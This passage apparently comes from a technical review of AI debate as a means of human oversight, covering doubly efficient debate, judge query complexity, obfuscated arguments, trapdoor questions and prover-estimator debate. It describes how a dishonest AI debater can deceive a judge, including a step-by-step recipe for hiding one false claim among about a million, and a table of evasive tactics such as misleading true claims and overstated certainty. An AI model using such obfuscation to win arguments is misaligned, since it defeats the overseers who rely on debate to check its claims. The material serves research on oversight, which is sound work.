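The halving protocol, in which Bob repeatedly picks half of the computation to dispute, also needs only a fixed number of questions. But the judge reads a snapshot of the program's memory in each round, so its time grows with S log T, where S is the size of the memory and T is the number of steps. If a million-step program uses 1,000 bits of memory, the judge reads about 20 snapshots of 1,000 bits each. Writing out every step makes the debate much longer, with a million entries for the same program, but the judge reads only the disputed entry and the ones it depends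 on. For programs without an oracle, the judge's time in the best single-helper protocol that the paper cites grows with the square of the memory size.

People answer the judge's questions only during training. Afterwards, Alice and Bob still debate each new task, and users trust Alice's output unless Bob objects. The 2018 proposal allowed a trained model to answer alone, so this version depends more on a working opponent in everyday use.

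Chen and colleagues object that debate requires two equally able models, one of them truthful. The 2023 definition partly answers the objection about ability, because the honest debater wins in polynomial time even against an opponent with unlimited time. However, both debaters in the theorem have access to the oracle, so the honest one must predict what people would say about any question that comes up. If Bob can't do this, or doesn't want to object, Alice's false record stands.

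### When the debaters must find the solution themselves

So far, we have assumed that everyone knows what program to run. More often, a person asks for a result, such as a contract that protects a tenant, and can recognise a good one only after long study. In that case, Alice first proposes a solution, which complexity theorists call a witness. The program is the procedure for checking it, such as reading every clause and asking whether it protects the tenant. Alice writes out the whole check, and Bob points to a step.

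The work required of the judge and the honest debater depends on T as before, but T is now the length of the check. A debate can therefore use a fixed number of human judgments to verify a solution that people could check by thinking for months. This covers every problem in NP with an oracle for human judgment. Brown-Cohen and colleagues consider this arguably the most important case for oversight, because it includes an AI system that proposes a plan and argues that the plan will work.

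The theorem assumes the honest debaters already have the solution and counts only the work of checking it. Finding a good contract may take far longer. If Alice proposes a bad one and loses, the judge learns that this contract fails but not whether a better one exists.

### When people disagree

Brown-Cohen and colleagues give the example of a researcher who wants to know whether caffeine improves learning in college students. She writes a plan for two models, Alice and Bob, to follow. It tells them to search for studies, discard any with clear methodological flaws, and keep only randomised trials that measured final exam results after at least six weeks. They should then combine the results statistically and examine why the studies differ. Alice carries out the plan and quotes the text behind each decision, and Bob checks her work.

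Suppose three-quarters of people would say that a study has a clear flaw. Then Alice has no single correct line to write. She could keep this study and discard others to suit her conclusion, and each decision would match what some people would say. This is the problem of the 1,000 coin flips that all come up heads, which the 2018 paper could not solve.

The solution is to let neither debater choose the answer. Alice states the probability that a person would call the study flawed, say 0.75. A copy of Alice and a copy of Bob then each name a number between 0 and 1, without seeing the other's number. The debaters add the two numbers and drop the whole-number part. If the result is at most 0.75, the recorded answer is "flawed", and otherwise it is "sound". For example, 0.62 and 0.81 add up to 1.43, which becomes 0.43, so the recorded answer is "flawed".

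If at least one copy picks its number at random, the result is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, whatever the other copy does. A dishonest debater therefore can't influence the coin flip. Alice can still lie, but only about the probability.

Bob can stop the debate if he thinks she has done so. The judge then asks a sample of people whether this one study is flawed. If the share who say yes is close enough to 0.75, Alice wins the whole debate; otherwise Bob wins. If Bob never stops the debate, the last line of the record decides the outcome.

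In the version with a witness, the researcher supplies only the question about caffeine. Alice writes the plan and justifies every step. The program then consists of checking each justification and carrying out the plan.

### How sensitive the conclusion may be

Alice could also tell many small lies. Suppose a contract passes only if 1,000 people, each asked about a different clause, all approve. If 99.89% of people would approve each clause, the contract has about a 33% chance of passing. If Alice claims 99.99% for every clause, that chance appears to be about 90%. To expose one of these lies, the judge would have to ask thousands of people about a single clause, which is more work than asking one person about each of the 1,000 clauses.

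Brown-Cohen and colleagues exclude such cases with a condition on the program, which mathematicians call a Lipschitz condition. Let O be the true oracle and O′ any other oracle. A program is K-Lipschitz at O if, for every input,

|P(output is "yes" with O) − P(output is "yes" with O′)| < K × D,

where D is the largest difference between the two oracles' probabilities on any question. In the contract example, a change of 0.1 percentage points in each opinion changes the outcome by about 57 percentage points, so K is at least 570.

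Suppose instead that the contract passes if most of the 1,000 people approve their clause, and three in four people would approve any given clause. Then K is below 4, because support would have to fall to about half before the outcome changed much. If opinion is almost evenly split, K rises to about 25.

The judge tolerates less error in Alice's probabilities as K grows. The protocol sets d to 150K, rounded up, and the judge rules against Alice if her probability differs from the sample's by at least 1/(4d). For K = 1, this is 1/600, or about 0.17 percentage points. Halving the error in an estimated share takes four times as many people, so the number of human answers needed grows as K².

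The proof treats Alice's stated probabilities as coming from a slightly different group of people. As long as each is within 1/d of the truth, the condition guarantees that the chance of a "yes" changes by less than K/d, which is at most 1/150. Bob has reason to stop the debate if an error is larger. To avoid false alarms, he stops it only if her probability differs from his own estimate by at least 1/(2d), which is twice the judge's tolerance.

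| Protocol | Each honest debater's time | Judge's time | Human answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Halving, memory S | T log T | S log T | fixed number |
| Writing out every step | T log T | l log T | fixed number |
| The same, when people disagree | K² T log T | K² + l log T | K² |

All the entries leave out constant factors, which are very large for the last row. With K = 1, the paper's formula gives about 20 million human answers for the one disputed step. Some of this comes from loose bounds in the proof, but even an ordinary opinion poll would need about 350,000 people to measure an evenly split opinion to within 1/600 with 95% confidence. The honest debaters also estimate probabilities by sampling. For a program with 1,000 steps and K = 1, each would simulate about 50 million human answers at every step, although a model that could state accurate probabilities directly wouldn't need to.

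K must also be well below the square root of T, the number of steps in the program, for the protocol to need fewer human answers than the program itself. Every program has a K of at most about T, but that bound is too weak to guarantee this. Brown-Cohen and colleagues consider the most interesting case to be a K that stays fixed as T grows.

The guarantee is also weaker than before. If the program gives the right answer at least two-thirds of the time, the honest debater wins at least 60% of debates. Taking the majority verdict of about 130 debates would raise this to 99%.

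*Stochastic doubly-efficient debate formalization* contains a computer-checked version of this proof, written in Lean. It replaces the debaters' coin flip with an outside source of randomness. Its constants differ from those in the paper, and Brown-Cohen and colleagues recommend trusting the ones in Lean.

### How few bits can a judge read?

In 2026, Brown-Cohen and colleagues, a larger group that included the same three researchers, studied in more detail how much the judge must read. They defined the debate query complexity of a function f, which takes an n-bit question and returns "yes" or "no", as the smallest number of bits a judge must be able to read to always reach the right verdict when the honest debater plays optimally. The judge can read bits of both the question and the debate, choosing each bit based on what it has already read. The debate can be any length.

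Their main tool applies the same device to a circuit of simple gates that each combine two bits into one. Alice argues that the answer is "no", so she must claim that the final gate outputs 0. She writes down the value of every gate. Bob replies with the number of one gate, and the judge checks whether Alice's value for that gate follows from the values she gave its two inputs. Bob can instead point out that Alice gave the final gate the value 1, if she did.

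For a circuit of 2^20 gates, or about a million, Bob's gate number has 20 bits. The judge reads those, then the gate's value and its two inputs, which makes 23 bits. In general,

debate query complexity ≤ log₂(number of gates) + 3.

Doubling the size of the circuit adds only one bit to what the judge reads. For circuits with few layers, the judge can read even fewer bits if the debaters work down from the final gate. Suppose the final gate is an AND, which gives 1 only if both inputs are 1. If Alice says it gives 0, she names an input that she says is 0. If that input comes from an OR gate, both of the OR gate's inputs must be 0 for Alice to be right, so Bob names one that he says is 1. They continue until they reach a bit of the question, and the judge reads that bit and one bit per layer.

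For some circuits of that size, the judge can't do much better than reading 23 bits. Suppose the question has 2^20 bits and asks whether an odd number of them are 1. A circuit can answer it with 2^20 − 1 gates that each test whether two bits differ, so reading 23 bits is enough. A judge who reads only 20 bits starts at one position, then reads one of two positions depending on the first bit, then one of four, and so on. Across all paths, it can reach at most 2^20 − 1 positions. At least one bit of the question is therefore not on any path, but changing that bit changes the answer, so the judge needs to read at least 21 bits.

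The same argument shows that any function that depends on every bit of the question needs at least slightly more than log₂ n queries, which is about 20 for a million-bit question. If the smallest circuit for that question had n² gates, or a trillion, the protocol would require 43. The lower bound therefore doesn't support the 2026 paper's conclusion that about 20 queries are enough however complex the problem is.

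### Why better lower bounds are hard to prove

Proving that some problem requires noticeably more reading would solve a problem in circuit complexity that researchers have long been stuck on. Suppose that someone showed that a function in NP has a debate query complexity of at least log₂ n + 6. The upper bound for circuits then gives

log₂ n + 6 ≤ log₂(number of gates) + 3,

so every circuit for the function must have at least 8n gates. A counting argument shows that most functions need vastly larger circuits, but it doesn't identify any particular one. For a specific function in NP, the best lower bound that Brown-Cohen and colleagues cite is about 5n gates.

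Either the judge needs to read extremely few bits for every function that a computer can calculate efficiently, or some functions require more, and proving this would be a breakthrough. The researchers hope that someone can find such a proof by studying debates, where the only thing to count is the number of bits the judge reads.

### What PSPACE/poly means

The problems whose debate query complexity is at most a constant times log n are exactly those in PSPACE/poly. The "/poly" means that for each question length n, the algorithm also receives an advice string, which has length polynomial in n and is assumed to be correct. The same string serves all 2^n questions of that length and is too short to list their answers. But it can contain facts that are hard or impossible to compute. For example, a single bit for each n could record whether the nth computer program ever stops.

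Advice is involved because the definition of debate query complexity allows a different judge for each question length and doesn't require a method for constructing the judges. A problem can therefore have low debate query complexity even if nobody could ever write down the judges.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that every problem in PSPACE/poly has a debate in which the judge reads only a logarithmic number of bits. They start from the theorem that debate equals PSPACE, which supplies a debate whose judge reads the whole transcript and decides in polynomial time. A circuit of polynomial size can carry out that judge's computation, with any advice built in. After the original debate, Alice writes down every gate of this circuit, Bob points to one, and a new judge checks it. For a question of n = 1,000 bits and a circuit of n³ (one billion) gates, the new judge reads 33 bits.

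Repeating the trick on the new judge doesn't reduce the reading further. A judge who reads 33 bits may need a circuit with about 2^33 gates, and checking a circuit that size would require reading 36 bits.

The other half of the proof starts with a judge who reads at most a log₂ n bits, for some fixed a. Over all possible paths, this judge can read fewer than n^a positions, so the advice can be a polynomial-size table that lists which position to read next and which verdict to give.

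The debate might still be extremely long, so the proof removes every round that the judge never reads. A debater's later moves may depend on what the opponent said in a removed round, but the honest debater can imagine any legal move by the opponent and continue from there, since an optimal strategy wins against all of them. The resulting debate has polynomial length, and an algorithm with polynomial memory can work out who wins it.

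### Why random choices save little

A judge who can flip coins and may be wrong up to a third of the time still has to read at least log₂ n − 3 bits if the answer depends on every bit of the question. For the question about an odd number of 1s, allowing coin flips and errors reduces the minimum from 21 bits to 17.

To see why, take two questions that differ in a single bit and have opposite answers. Suppose Alice argues for "no" as she honestly would on the question whose answer is "no", and Bob argues for "yes" as he honestly would on the other. The debate is then the same for both questions, and one debater is honest in each case, so the judge can tell which question is real only by reading the differing bit. There is such a pair for each of the n bits, and a judge who reads too little will miss most of these bits.

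This is consistent with the theorem by Condon and colleagues that a judge who flips coins needs to read only a fixed number of bits for any problem in PSPACE, because they let the judge read the entire question and counted only the bits of the debate. The 2026 definition also counts bits of the question, which the judge can't do without. When a person supervises work based on a long document, reading the document takes effort too, so the 2026 count is closer to the practical problem.

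### What the debaters must be able to write down

The 2026 definition assumes all-powerful debaters. For a problem with a small circuit, Alice and Bob need little of that power, because each can calculate every gate once. For the hardest problems in PSPACE, however, every known method takes exponential time, so a judge who reads only 33 bits may be relying on an honest debater that nobody could build. Brown-Cohen and colleagues leave open whether the judge can read so little when the debaters have limited computing power.

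The count also doesn't measure how hard each bit is to judge. Anyone can check an AND gate in a few seconds, but a single step in a legal argument may take an expert a day. The proof for PSPACE/poly requires the judge's reasoning to be a known circuit, so that Alice can write out its gates, and there is no such circuit for a human judge. The researchers list questions to people about their values as an open problem, and also ask whether debates between real language models would show the predicted savings.

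Doubly efficient debate allows for human judgment and for debaters with limited time, but Alice has to write out the complete argument in steps that people could check. This is realistic for the caffeine review, where the argument consists of a few thousand decisions about studies. It is less realistic for a model that has learned to spot a disease in X-rays from millions of examples, because the model may be fast and correct but unable to produce a record that a doctor could follow line by line.

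Some arguments are too long to write out, though debaters could explore them one branch at a time, as in the original proof that debate equals PSPACE. Brown-Cohen and colleagues warn that this lets a dishonest debater quickly produce a flawed argument that an honest debater would need exponential time to refute. They ask whether an intermediate model could avoid both problems, and *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025) proposes one.

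## When can a false argument be built that nobody can refute?

Doubly efficient debate does not help when a model relies on learned shortcuts and the version that people could check is too long to write out. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* (Brown-Cohen and Irving, 2024) considers how much longer that version could be than the model's own reasoning. According to the extended Church-Turing thesis, a simple standard computer can imitate any computation with at most a polynomial slowdown, so people could in principle retrace whatever the model does. But a polynomial slowdown can still be enormous. For n = 10, n^100 is a 1 followed by 100 zeros. Even a much milder slowdown could require Alice to write as many steps as there are items in her training data.

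Recursive debate tries to avoid writing all of this out. Alice gives a short argument in her own terms, Bob disputes one step, and Alice expands only that step. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* gives an example from code review. Bob says a function in Alice's program returns the wrong value for a certain input. Alice traces the function line by line, and Bob disputes the line that calls a software library. Alice cites the library's documentation, and Bob replies that the live system runs a different version. The judge looks up the version number without having to understand the rest of the program.

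### Two oracles

Brown-Cohen and Irving's model has one oracle, H, for human judgment and another, D, for the AI's learned shortcuts. Each answers a question with 0, 1 or "don't know". D knows the answer whenever H does, and sometimes when H doesn't. The two are also connected, because some program M can work out any of D's answers by consulting only H:

M^H(z) = D(z) for every question z, in about c(|z|) steps,

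where |z| is the length of the question and c is a cost function. People can therefore check any of the AI's shortcuts if somebody pays the cost of expanding it.

Suppose Alice's argument has 1,000 steps that each consult D, and each of these expands into 1,000 steps that people can check. The full version has a million steps. In a recursive debate, Alice writes her 1,000 steps, Bob picks one, Alice expands it into 1,000 more, and Bob picks one of those for the judge to check, so Alice writes only 2,000 steps. With k levels of t steps each, she writes kt steps instead of t^k. Four levels of 1,000 steps require her to write 4,000 steps instead of a trillion.

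The saving depends on Bob picking a false step at every level. In doubly efficient debate, he can do this by running the program himself and comparing records. Here, D may answer "don't know" to every question in Alice's argument, and Alice can still write down 0 or 1.

### One false statement in eight

Bob can show that 8,051, the product of 83 and 97, is composite without finding either factor. If it were prime, dividing 2^8,050 by 8,051 would leave a remainder of 1, by Fermat's little theorem. The remainder is actually 2,274, which Bob can calculate with about a dozen squarings, keeping only the remainder after each one.

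Alice falsely claims that 8,051 is prime. If it were composite, it would have a factor between 2 and 89, so she splits that range into eight intervals of eleven numbers, from 2–12 up to 79–89, and states for each one that it contains no factor. Her first seven statements are true, but the last is false because 83 is a factor of 8,051.

With a number this small, Bob finds the false statement by trying a few divisions. Suppose instead that the number has 600 digits and is the product of two secret primes. A test like Fermat's still needs only about 2,000 squarings, so both debaters know that the number is composite and that exactly one of Alice's eight statements is false, but neither knows which one. Anyone who could identify the false statement could keep splitting its interval until only the factor was left, and nobody has published a fast way to factor such numbers on an ordinary computer.

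Alice can write the argument without knowing where the flaw is. Bob has to guess which interval contains it, with a one in eight chance of being right, and guess again each time Alice splits the interval he picked. He loses if any guess is wrong, and for a 600-digit number his chance of getting them all right is about one in 10^300.

Barnes and Christiano (2020), in *Debate update*, call this an obfuscated argument. Both debaters know that the conclusion is wrong, but the argument has so many steps that neither can realistically find the few flawed ones that make it invalid.

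The judge has no good rule for such cases. A judge who accepts every argument in which the opponent can't locate a flaw will accept false arguments like Alice's. If the judge instead rejects any argument that the opponent says is flawed somewhere, honest arguments will be rejected too, because a dishonest opponent can always say this. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025) describes obfuscation as a way for a dishonest debater to force a draw. Checking steps at random doesn't help much, because every step of an honest argument passes and so do almost all the steps of an obfuscated one. To tell them apart, the judge would have to do nearly all the checking that the debate was supposed to make unnecessary.

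Barnes and Christiano didn't think primality would defeat debate. Bob's argument rests on a proof that his test is reliable, and he could probably persuade the judge that a mistake in such a proof would be much easier to find than a factor. Alice's failure to find a mistake would then count in his favour. They were more worried about questions for which honest and dishonest arguments look alike.

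### Debating physics puzzles

Such questions had come up in the physics debates at OpenAI, which used puzzles from the book *Thinking Physics*. One puzzle is whether the water level rises, falls or stays the same when a floating ice cube containing a large air bubble melts. One debater defended the right answer and the other a clearly worse one.

Judges hired through a crowdwork site were often inattentive, so the researchers began to screen them. A judge had to answer all five critical reasoning questions correctly and get at least one easy physics question wrong. This kept careful readers who would still find the puzzles hard.

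The researchers ran debates until they saw how a dishonest debater could escape, then changed the rules and tried again. Barnes and colleagues explain that they gave up comparing average scores early on because they wanted honesty to have a clear advantage, and at first it didn't, even with clever judges who spent about an hour on a debate. By late 2020 the rules had grown considerably:

| Dishonest tactic | Rule that the researchers added |
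|---|---|
| Avoiding precise answers | Debaters state separate claims and objections, and the next round takes up only one |
| Making true claims that mislead when taken together | Debaters can also dispute whether the claims support the answer |
| Changing what a term means | Cross-examination |
| Raising the same point for ever | A debater pays part of its score to choose the next point |
| Overstating certainty | The score depends on how accurate a debater's stated probabilities are |

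The last rule covers the case where the true probability of a claim is 98% and the liar says 99.99%. If the judge preferred whoever's probability was closer to the outcome, the liar would win 98% of the time. Scoring the probabilities instead gives the honest debater a better score on average. It doesn't solve obfuscation, though, because a liar whose argument has one flaw in a million steps is caught in only about one debate in a million.

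Barnes and Christiano report that for every physics puzzle they were studying, it seemed possible to construct a dishonest argument that a judge couldn't tell from an honest one. In their general method, the dishonest debater looks for a statement that sounds like something an honest debater would say and would support her answer, but has about an even chance of being false if her answer is wrong. She then supports that statement with others of the same kind. After many rounds, either she is defending something true or she has collected so many false assumptions that she can easily argue for her answer.

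A version in formal logic shows why the flaw is so hard to find. Suppose Alice must defend a false claim F. She picks a statement A that neither debater can settle, and claims both "A" and "if A, then F". An "if" statement is false only when its first part is true and its second part is false. So if A is true, Alice's second claim is false, and if A is false, her first claim is false.

She then picks another unsettled statement, B, and defends A with two new claims, "if B, then A" and "if the previous claim is true, then A is true". If A is true, both claims are true. If A is false, exactly one is false, the first if B is true and the second if B is false. She defends "if A, then F" in the same way with a statement C. She now has four claims, exactly one of which is false, and each is equally likely to be the false one. After twenty levels, she has about a million claims, only one of which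 is false.

The honest arguments were also long and had many steps that all had to hold, so neither feature is enough to identify a false argument of this kind. Two of the honest arguments already had about 30 claims each when the researchers had expanded their trees less than halfway. To side with the honest debater at the end of a branch, a judge often had to be at least 99% sure of something, which the researchers thought was probably too much to ask.

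The published evidence consists of worked examples. Barnes and Christiano give no figures for how often obfuscated arguments fooled judges, and when a reader asked whether other experts had tried to find the flaws, the answer was "not systematically". Geoffrey Irving and others had already pointed out that optimal play might be too hard for real debaters. The experiments added the finding that people arguing in ordinary language could often create such situations on purpose.

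Barnes and Christiano concluded that they had been too optimistic about debate. If the debaters are limited to polynomial time, they wrote, a judge can trust only conclusions in MA, which is roughly NP with a judge who may flip coins. In the theorems for debaters with unlimited computation, the judge could decide problems in PSPACE, or in NEXP with cross-examination.

### How many flaws does a lie need?

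Barnes and Christiano described two kinds of argument that a judge could still trust. Some are short enough that random checks would find a flaw. Others can fail only if they contain many flaws.

Li, Xun and colleagues (2026) quantify robustness in *How to Have a Sensitive Debate*. Suppose a claim counts as true if most of 99 published papers are correct and support it, and Alice says that 66 do. If the claim is false, at most 49 do, so she is wrong about at least 17 of the 66. Bob can pick one of the 66 at random and have a better than one in four chance of finding one she is wrong about, without knowing anything about the papers. If Alice says that only 50 papers qualify, the claim can be false even if she is wrong about just one, so Bob's chance can fall to one in 50. If the rule required all 99 papers to qualify, his chance could be as low as one in 99.

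The measure ρ is called fractional block sensitivity. If Bob picks a subclaim at random, using the best probabilities, he can guarantee himself a 1/ρ chance of picking a false one, wherever Alice has hidden her errors. The value of ρ is just under 4 when Alice claims 66 papers, 50 when she claims 50, and 99 when all the papers must agree. In a debate with d levels, Bob has at least a 1/ρ^d chance of reaching a false statement at the bottom. With five levels, that chance is better than one in 900 for the 66-paper argument and about one in 9.5 billion if every subclaim must hold.

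Li and colleagues also prove that no other way of checking the same tree of subclaims does much better, provided that human judgment is a black box and each branch ends in a different question to a person. Even if the judge can see the whole tree and has an honest Bob to help, they need roughly ρ^d answers from the oracle, counting Bob's own predictions of what people would say.

The bound does not rule out Bob exposing Alice by some other means. Li and colleagues suggest that he might be able to exploit the limits on what she can compute, and Brown-Cohen and Irving explored a similar idea two years earlier.

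### Planting a question with a known answer

Alice's argument about primality requires her to know which intervals contain factors. Under Brown-Cohen and Irving's proposal, Bob can test whether she has that ability. He secretly multiplies two primes, say 61 and 131, to get 7,991. He then asks a copy of Alice that hasn't seen the debate whether 7,991 has a factor between 57 and 67. If the copy says no, Bob shows the judge the factor 61. For larger numbers, Bob still only has to multiply, whereas the copy would have to factor the product.

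In cryptography, a "trapdoor" is hidden information that makes a hard problem easy. Here, the two primes are Bob's trapdoor. Under the modified rules, Bob can either dispute a step of Alice's argument as before or ask a trapdoor question. If the copy doesn't answer correctly, Bob may continue the debate on that question, where he knows how to win. Otherwise, he must return to disputing a step of the original argument.

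This works only if Bob can produce questions together with their answers, and Alice can't tell those questions from the ones that come up in real debates. If Bob always used unusually small primes, for instance, the copy might recognise a planted number and truthfully say that it can't answer questions about such numbers.

Proof-of-work puzzles, which Bitcoin miners solve, fail the first condition. In such a puzzle, the solver gets a random string x and must find a second string w so that hashing the two together gives a fixed output, such as all zeros. To plant a puzzle, Bob would need a matching x and w, and with a good hash function he can't find such a pair without doing the work of solving a puzzle. Alice could therefore make false claims about which batches of strings contain a solution, and Bob would have no trapdoor question to test her with.

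A small change to the puzzle makes planting easy. If the puzzle instead asks for a w that gives a specified output y, and y varies from puzzle to puzzle, Bob can choose x and w at random, hash them and announce the result as y. The same method works for satisfiability. Bob first chooses a setting of the variables, then places the NOTs so that this setting makes the formula true. Brown-Cohen and Irving suspect that planting is easy in these cases because Bob is free to choose the output last.

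Brown-Cohen and Irving also considered the general condition that each type of question comes up about as often as its opposite, which would guarantee trapdoors. Bob could then take any candidate solution and ask whichever version of the question it solves. But the opposite of an easy question can be very hard. A computer can quickly find out whether a rail network has a route of at most 20 stops between two stations. Finding out whether it has a route of more than 20 stops that never visits a station twice becomes intractable as the network and the number of stops grow. An honest Alice who can answer the first type of question would fail a test that included the second, so they rejected the condition as unreasonable.

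A commenter on their post raised a simpler objection, that the copy of Alice could just say "I don't know". Bob would then not have caught the copy in a lie, and the original Alice could claim that she happens to understand her own number. The authors replied that they would need an argument that the planted questions and the real ones are about equally difficult. Repeated answers of "I don't know" would then be evidence that Alice can't reliably answer the real ones either. They did not know how to state this assumption in a useful form, and were by then working on a different protocol.

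### Are such arguments common outside cryptography?

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* takes the physics experiments as a sign that obfuscated arguments might arise in practice, since obfuscation "emerged naturally" there and some debates may tend toward it. This reads a lot into the experiments, because the researchers had told one debater to defend a wrong answer and were looking for strategies that would break their rules. The results show that a debater determined to deceive can use obfuscation, but they are weaker evidence of how often training would lead a model to use it.

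A better reason for concern comes from Barnes and Christiano, who argue that experts can often be 90% confident in an answer for good reasons, but can much less often write out a case for it that a layperson could check step by step. Experts rely on concepts and instincts built up from experience, which may not help them find the flaw in an argument that takes a different route. Mathematicians have believed some incorrect proofs for years. In an interview with Filan (2021), Barnes described a model that relies on a rule of thumb because the rule worked on all of the model's training data. To check that claim in a debate, someone would have to go back through the data.

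One reader suggested that the honest debater could start a second debate about whether the opponent's argument is obfuscated. The reply was that an expert may suspect obfuscation only because of a feeling that this approach to the problem gets messy, and that feeling is hard to justify to someone who hasn't solved many similar problems.

However, a commenter on the 2024 post pointed out that an obfuscated argument must spread the chance of error over a great many steps. That is easy with prime factors, but it may be difficult for most subjects, and it may be possible to tell that it is. The commenter considered one of the least favourable cases, a model that has learned to translate a language from text in that language alone. There may be no short argument for any of its translations, but a false translation might still contradict itself fairly soon.

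A reply in the same thread distinguished weak obfuscation from the kind in the primality example. Weak obfuscation is common. If Alice is asked for the best bridge design, for example, she may offer the best she has found so far while knowing that more work would turn up a better one. Bob can win such a debate if he gets more computing time, and the judge can learn something by seeing whether the verdict changes when Alice gets more time instead. In the primality example, extra time doesn't help Bob until he has enough to find a factor of the 600-digit number. If someone could show that refutation requires this much extra time only in problems with some special structure, a protocol might be able to exploit that structure.

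Nobody has shown this, and experiments with people can't rule out the danger, because AI models may be better than people at building false arguments that nobody can refute. Prover-estimator debate therefore asks Bob only how likely each of Alice's subclaims is to be true, without requiring him to find the flaw.

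## Can estimated probabilities stop hidden flaws from winning?

In prover-estimator debate, Alice splits her claim into subclaims, and Bob estimates how likely each one is to be true. Alice must then pick a probability that is wrong and say whether it is too high or too low. Bob doesn't have to find the flaw in her argument, and if Alice doesn't know where it is either, she can only guess. *Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen and Irving, 2025) compares an argument whose flaw neither side can locate to a program written as one giant function. The program is probably full of bugs, but its author may have no better idea than the reviewer where they are.

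*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* introduced the protocol in June 2025. Its authors revised it in July 2026 and state in a footnote that the main theorem of the earlier preprint was wrong. The correction changes which arguments the protocol can reward and how much work Bob may have to do.

### The rules

Alice is the prover and Bob is the estimator. Alice first answers the question "yes" or "no", and Bob gives the probability that the answer is "yes". A random draw with that probability then produces a "yes" or a "no", and Alice receives a small payment if it matches her answer. The debate continues as follows:

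1. Alice splits her claim into q subclaims and gives a rule for working out the claim from them.
2. Bob gives probabilities for the subclaims. They can depend on one another, so he can say, for example, that two subclaims will probably fail together.
3. Alice picks one subclaim and says whether Bob's probability for it is too high, too low or about right.
4. Alice splits that subclaim in the same way, and Bob gives probabilities for the new parts.

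Bob's new probabilities imply a probability for the subclaim Alice picked, and this may differ from his earlier one. Alice gains in proportion to the difference if she predicted its direction, and loses if she got it wrong. Suppose Bob gives a subclaim 70%, Alice says this is too low, and his estimates for its parts then imply 90%. Alice gains 0.2 times the stake for that round. If she had said "about right", she would have neither gained nor lost.

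In the last round, the judge decides whether the remaining claim is true and compares Bob's probability with the verdict. A copy of Alice that hasn't seen the debate supplies the evidence, so Alice can't tailor the evidence to the dispute. Bob loses whatever Alice gains, and the stakes rise each round.

### Eight intervals and one hidden factor

Suppose Alice again defends the false claim that a 600-digit number is prime by stating, for each of eight intervals, that the interval contains no factor. Bob knows the number is composite, so he gives "prime" a probability near zero, and Alice almost never receives the initial payment. She can gain only by finding errors in his later estimates.

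Bob knows that one of the eight statements is false, but not which one. He gives each a 1/8 chance of being false, and so a 7/8 chance of being true. Suppose Alice picks the third interval and says that 7/8 is too low, and the judge can check the statement at once. If she has no idea where the factor is, the statement is true seven times in eight, and she gains 1/8. Once in eight times it is false, and she loses 7/8. Her average gain is

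7/8 × 1/8 − 1/8 × 7/8 = 0.

She also averages zero if she says that 7/8 is too high.

Splitting the interval again doesn't help her. If she divides the third interval into eight parts, Bob gives each part a 1/64 chance of containing the factor. These chances add up to 1/8, which matches his earlier estimate, so he hasn't contradicted himself. In ordinary recursive debate, two such splits would have made him lose 63 times out of 64.

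Alice could do much better if she knew where the factor was. She would pick that interval, say Bob's 7/8 was too high, and gain 7/8. A reader of Brown-Cohen and Irving's post raised this case, and Irving answered that the debaters are meant to be the same model or similar ones, with the same learned heuristics. If Bob can also read Alice's reasoning or context, she shouldn't be able to hide a flaw she knows about. Irving accepted that this fails if Alice is a stronger or very different model, and that any result of this kind needs Bob to know what Alice knows.

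### How far an error can spread

The protocol must also work when Alice is right and Bob lies. She can expose him only if a large error about her conclusion forces him to make a noticeable error about one of her subclaims. The revised paper calls an argument with this property stable. An argument has stability constant ρ if probability estimates within ε of the truth for every subclaim always imply a probability within ρε of the truth for the conclusion.

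The paper's example is a drug that two-thirds of studies favor, which gives a stability constant of 4. Suppose 40 of 60 studies favor the drug, and Alice concludes that most of the studies do. Her conclusion is false only if at least ten of the 40 do not favor it. Bob can divide the 40 into four groups of ten, give each group a 10% chance that none of its studies favor the drug, and say that this never happens to two groups at once. His estimates then give each study a 90% chance of favoring the drug, which is only 10 percentage points too low, but they give the conclusion a 60% chance of being true, which is 40 points too low.

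If each of the 40 studies has at most a 10% chance of being wrong, the expected number of wrong ones is at most four, so Bob can't raise the chance that ten or more are wrong above 40%.

Li and colleagues base their own protocol on the equivalence between this kind of stability and a bound on fractional block sensitivity, which they use to measure how well an argument resists hidden flaws. The same bound therefore limits how thinly either a lying Alice or a lying Bob can spread an error.

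### What the 2026 revision corrected

The trick with four groups works because Bob's errors within a group occur together. His *marginal* probability that a study is right, which ignores the other studies, is 90%. His *conditional* probability, which takes them into account, falls to zero if he learns that another study in the same group is wrong.

The 2025 preprint defined stability with conditional probabilities. Its definition covered only estimates that stay close to the truth whatever Bob assumes about the earlier subclaims, which rules out the four groups. If Bob's errors were independent and each study had a 10% chance of being wrong, ten or more of the 40 would be wrong only about 0.5% of the time. The drug argument therefore looks extremely stable by the old definition, although Bob can make its conclusion wrong by 40 points.

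*Correlated evidence can quietly break debate's stability construction* describes a starker case, in which all the evidence for a claim shares a blind spot that rarely matters but makes every piece wrong when it does. Each piece has the same error rate as before, so checking them one at a time reveals nothing unusual. But anyone who learns that one piece is wrong can be certain that the rest are too.

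The preprint's theorem required a stability constant of 1/2, meaning that errors had to shrink from the subclaims to the conclusion. With marginal probabilities, an argument can meet this requirement only if its conclusion doesn't depend on the subclaims. Bob can always assign a 10% chance to whatever combination of answers would overturn the conclusion. He is then off by at most 10 percentage points on every subclaim and by exactly 10 on the conclusion, so the constant is at least 1. The revised protocol has to allow for errors that grow from one level to the next.

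### Why Bob gains nothing by spreading out a lie

Suppose the drug claim is true, but Bob gives it only a 60% chance. If he then gives honest probabilities for the studies, they imply that the claim has a 100% chance, and Alice gains from the 40-point difference. He can avoid this by being 10 points off on each study. When Alice picks one of them, he can be 2.5 points off on each piece of evidence behind it, provided that the evidence supports the study in the same two-to-one proportion. His error is therefore small by the time the judge checks anything.

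To make up for this, the stakes rise by a factor of ρ in each round, which here is 4.

| Where Bob stops lying | Difference exposed | Stake | Alice's gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| When he estimates the studies | 40 points | 1 | 40 |
| When he estimates the evidence behind one study | 10 points | 4 | 40 |
| Never, so the judge exposes the error | 2.5 points | 16 | 40 |

Mixing these strategies doesn't help Bob. Let e₀ be his error on the conclusion, e₁ his largest error on a study and e₂ his largest error on the evidence for the study that Alice picked. If Alice always picks the largest error and predicts its direction correctly, her average gain is at least

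(e₀ − 4e₁) + 4(e₁ − 4e₂) + 16e₂ = e₀.

The terms for the later errors cancel, so Bob pays for his first lie however he spreads it out.

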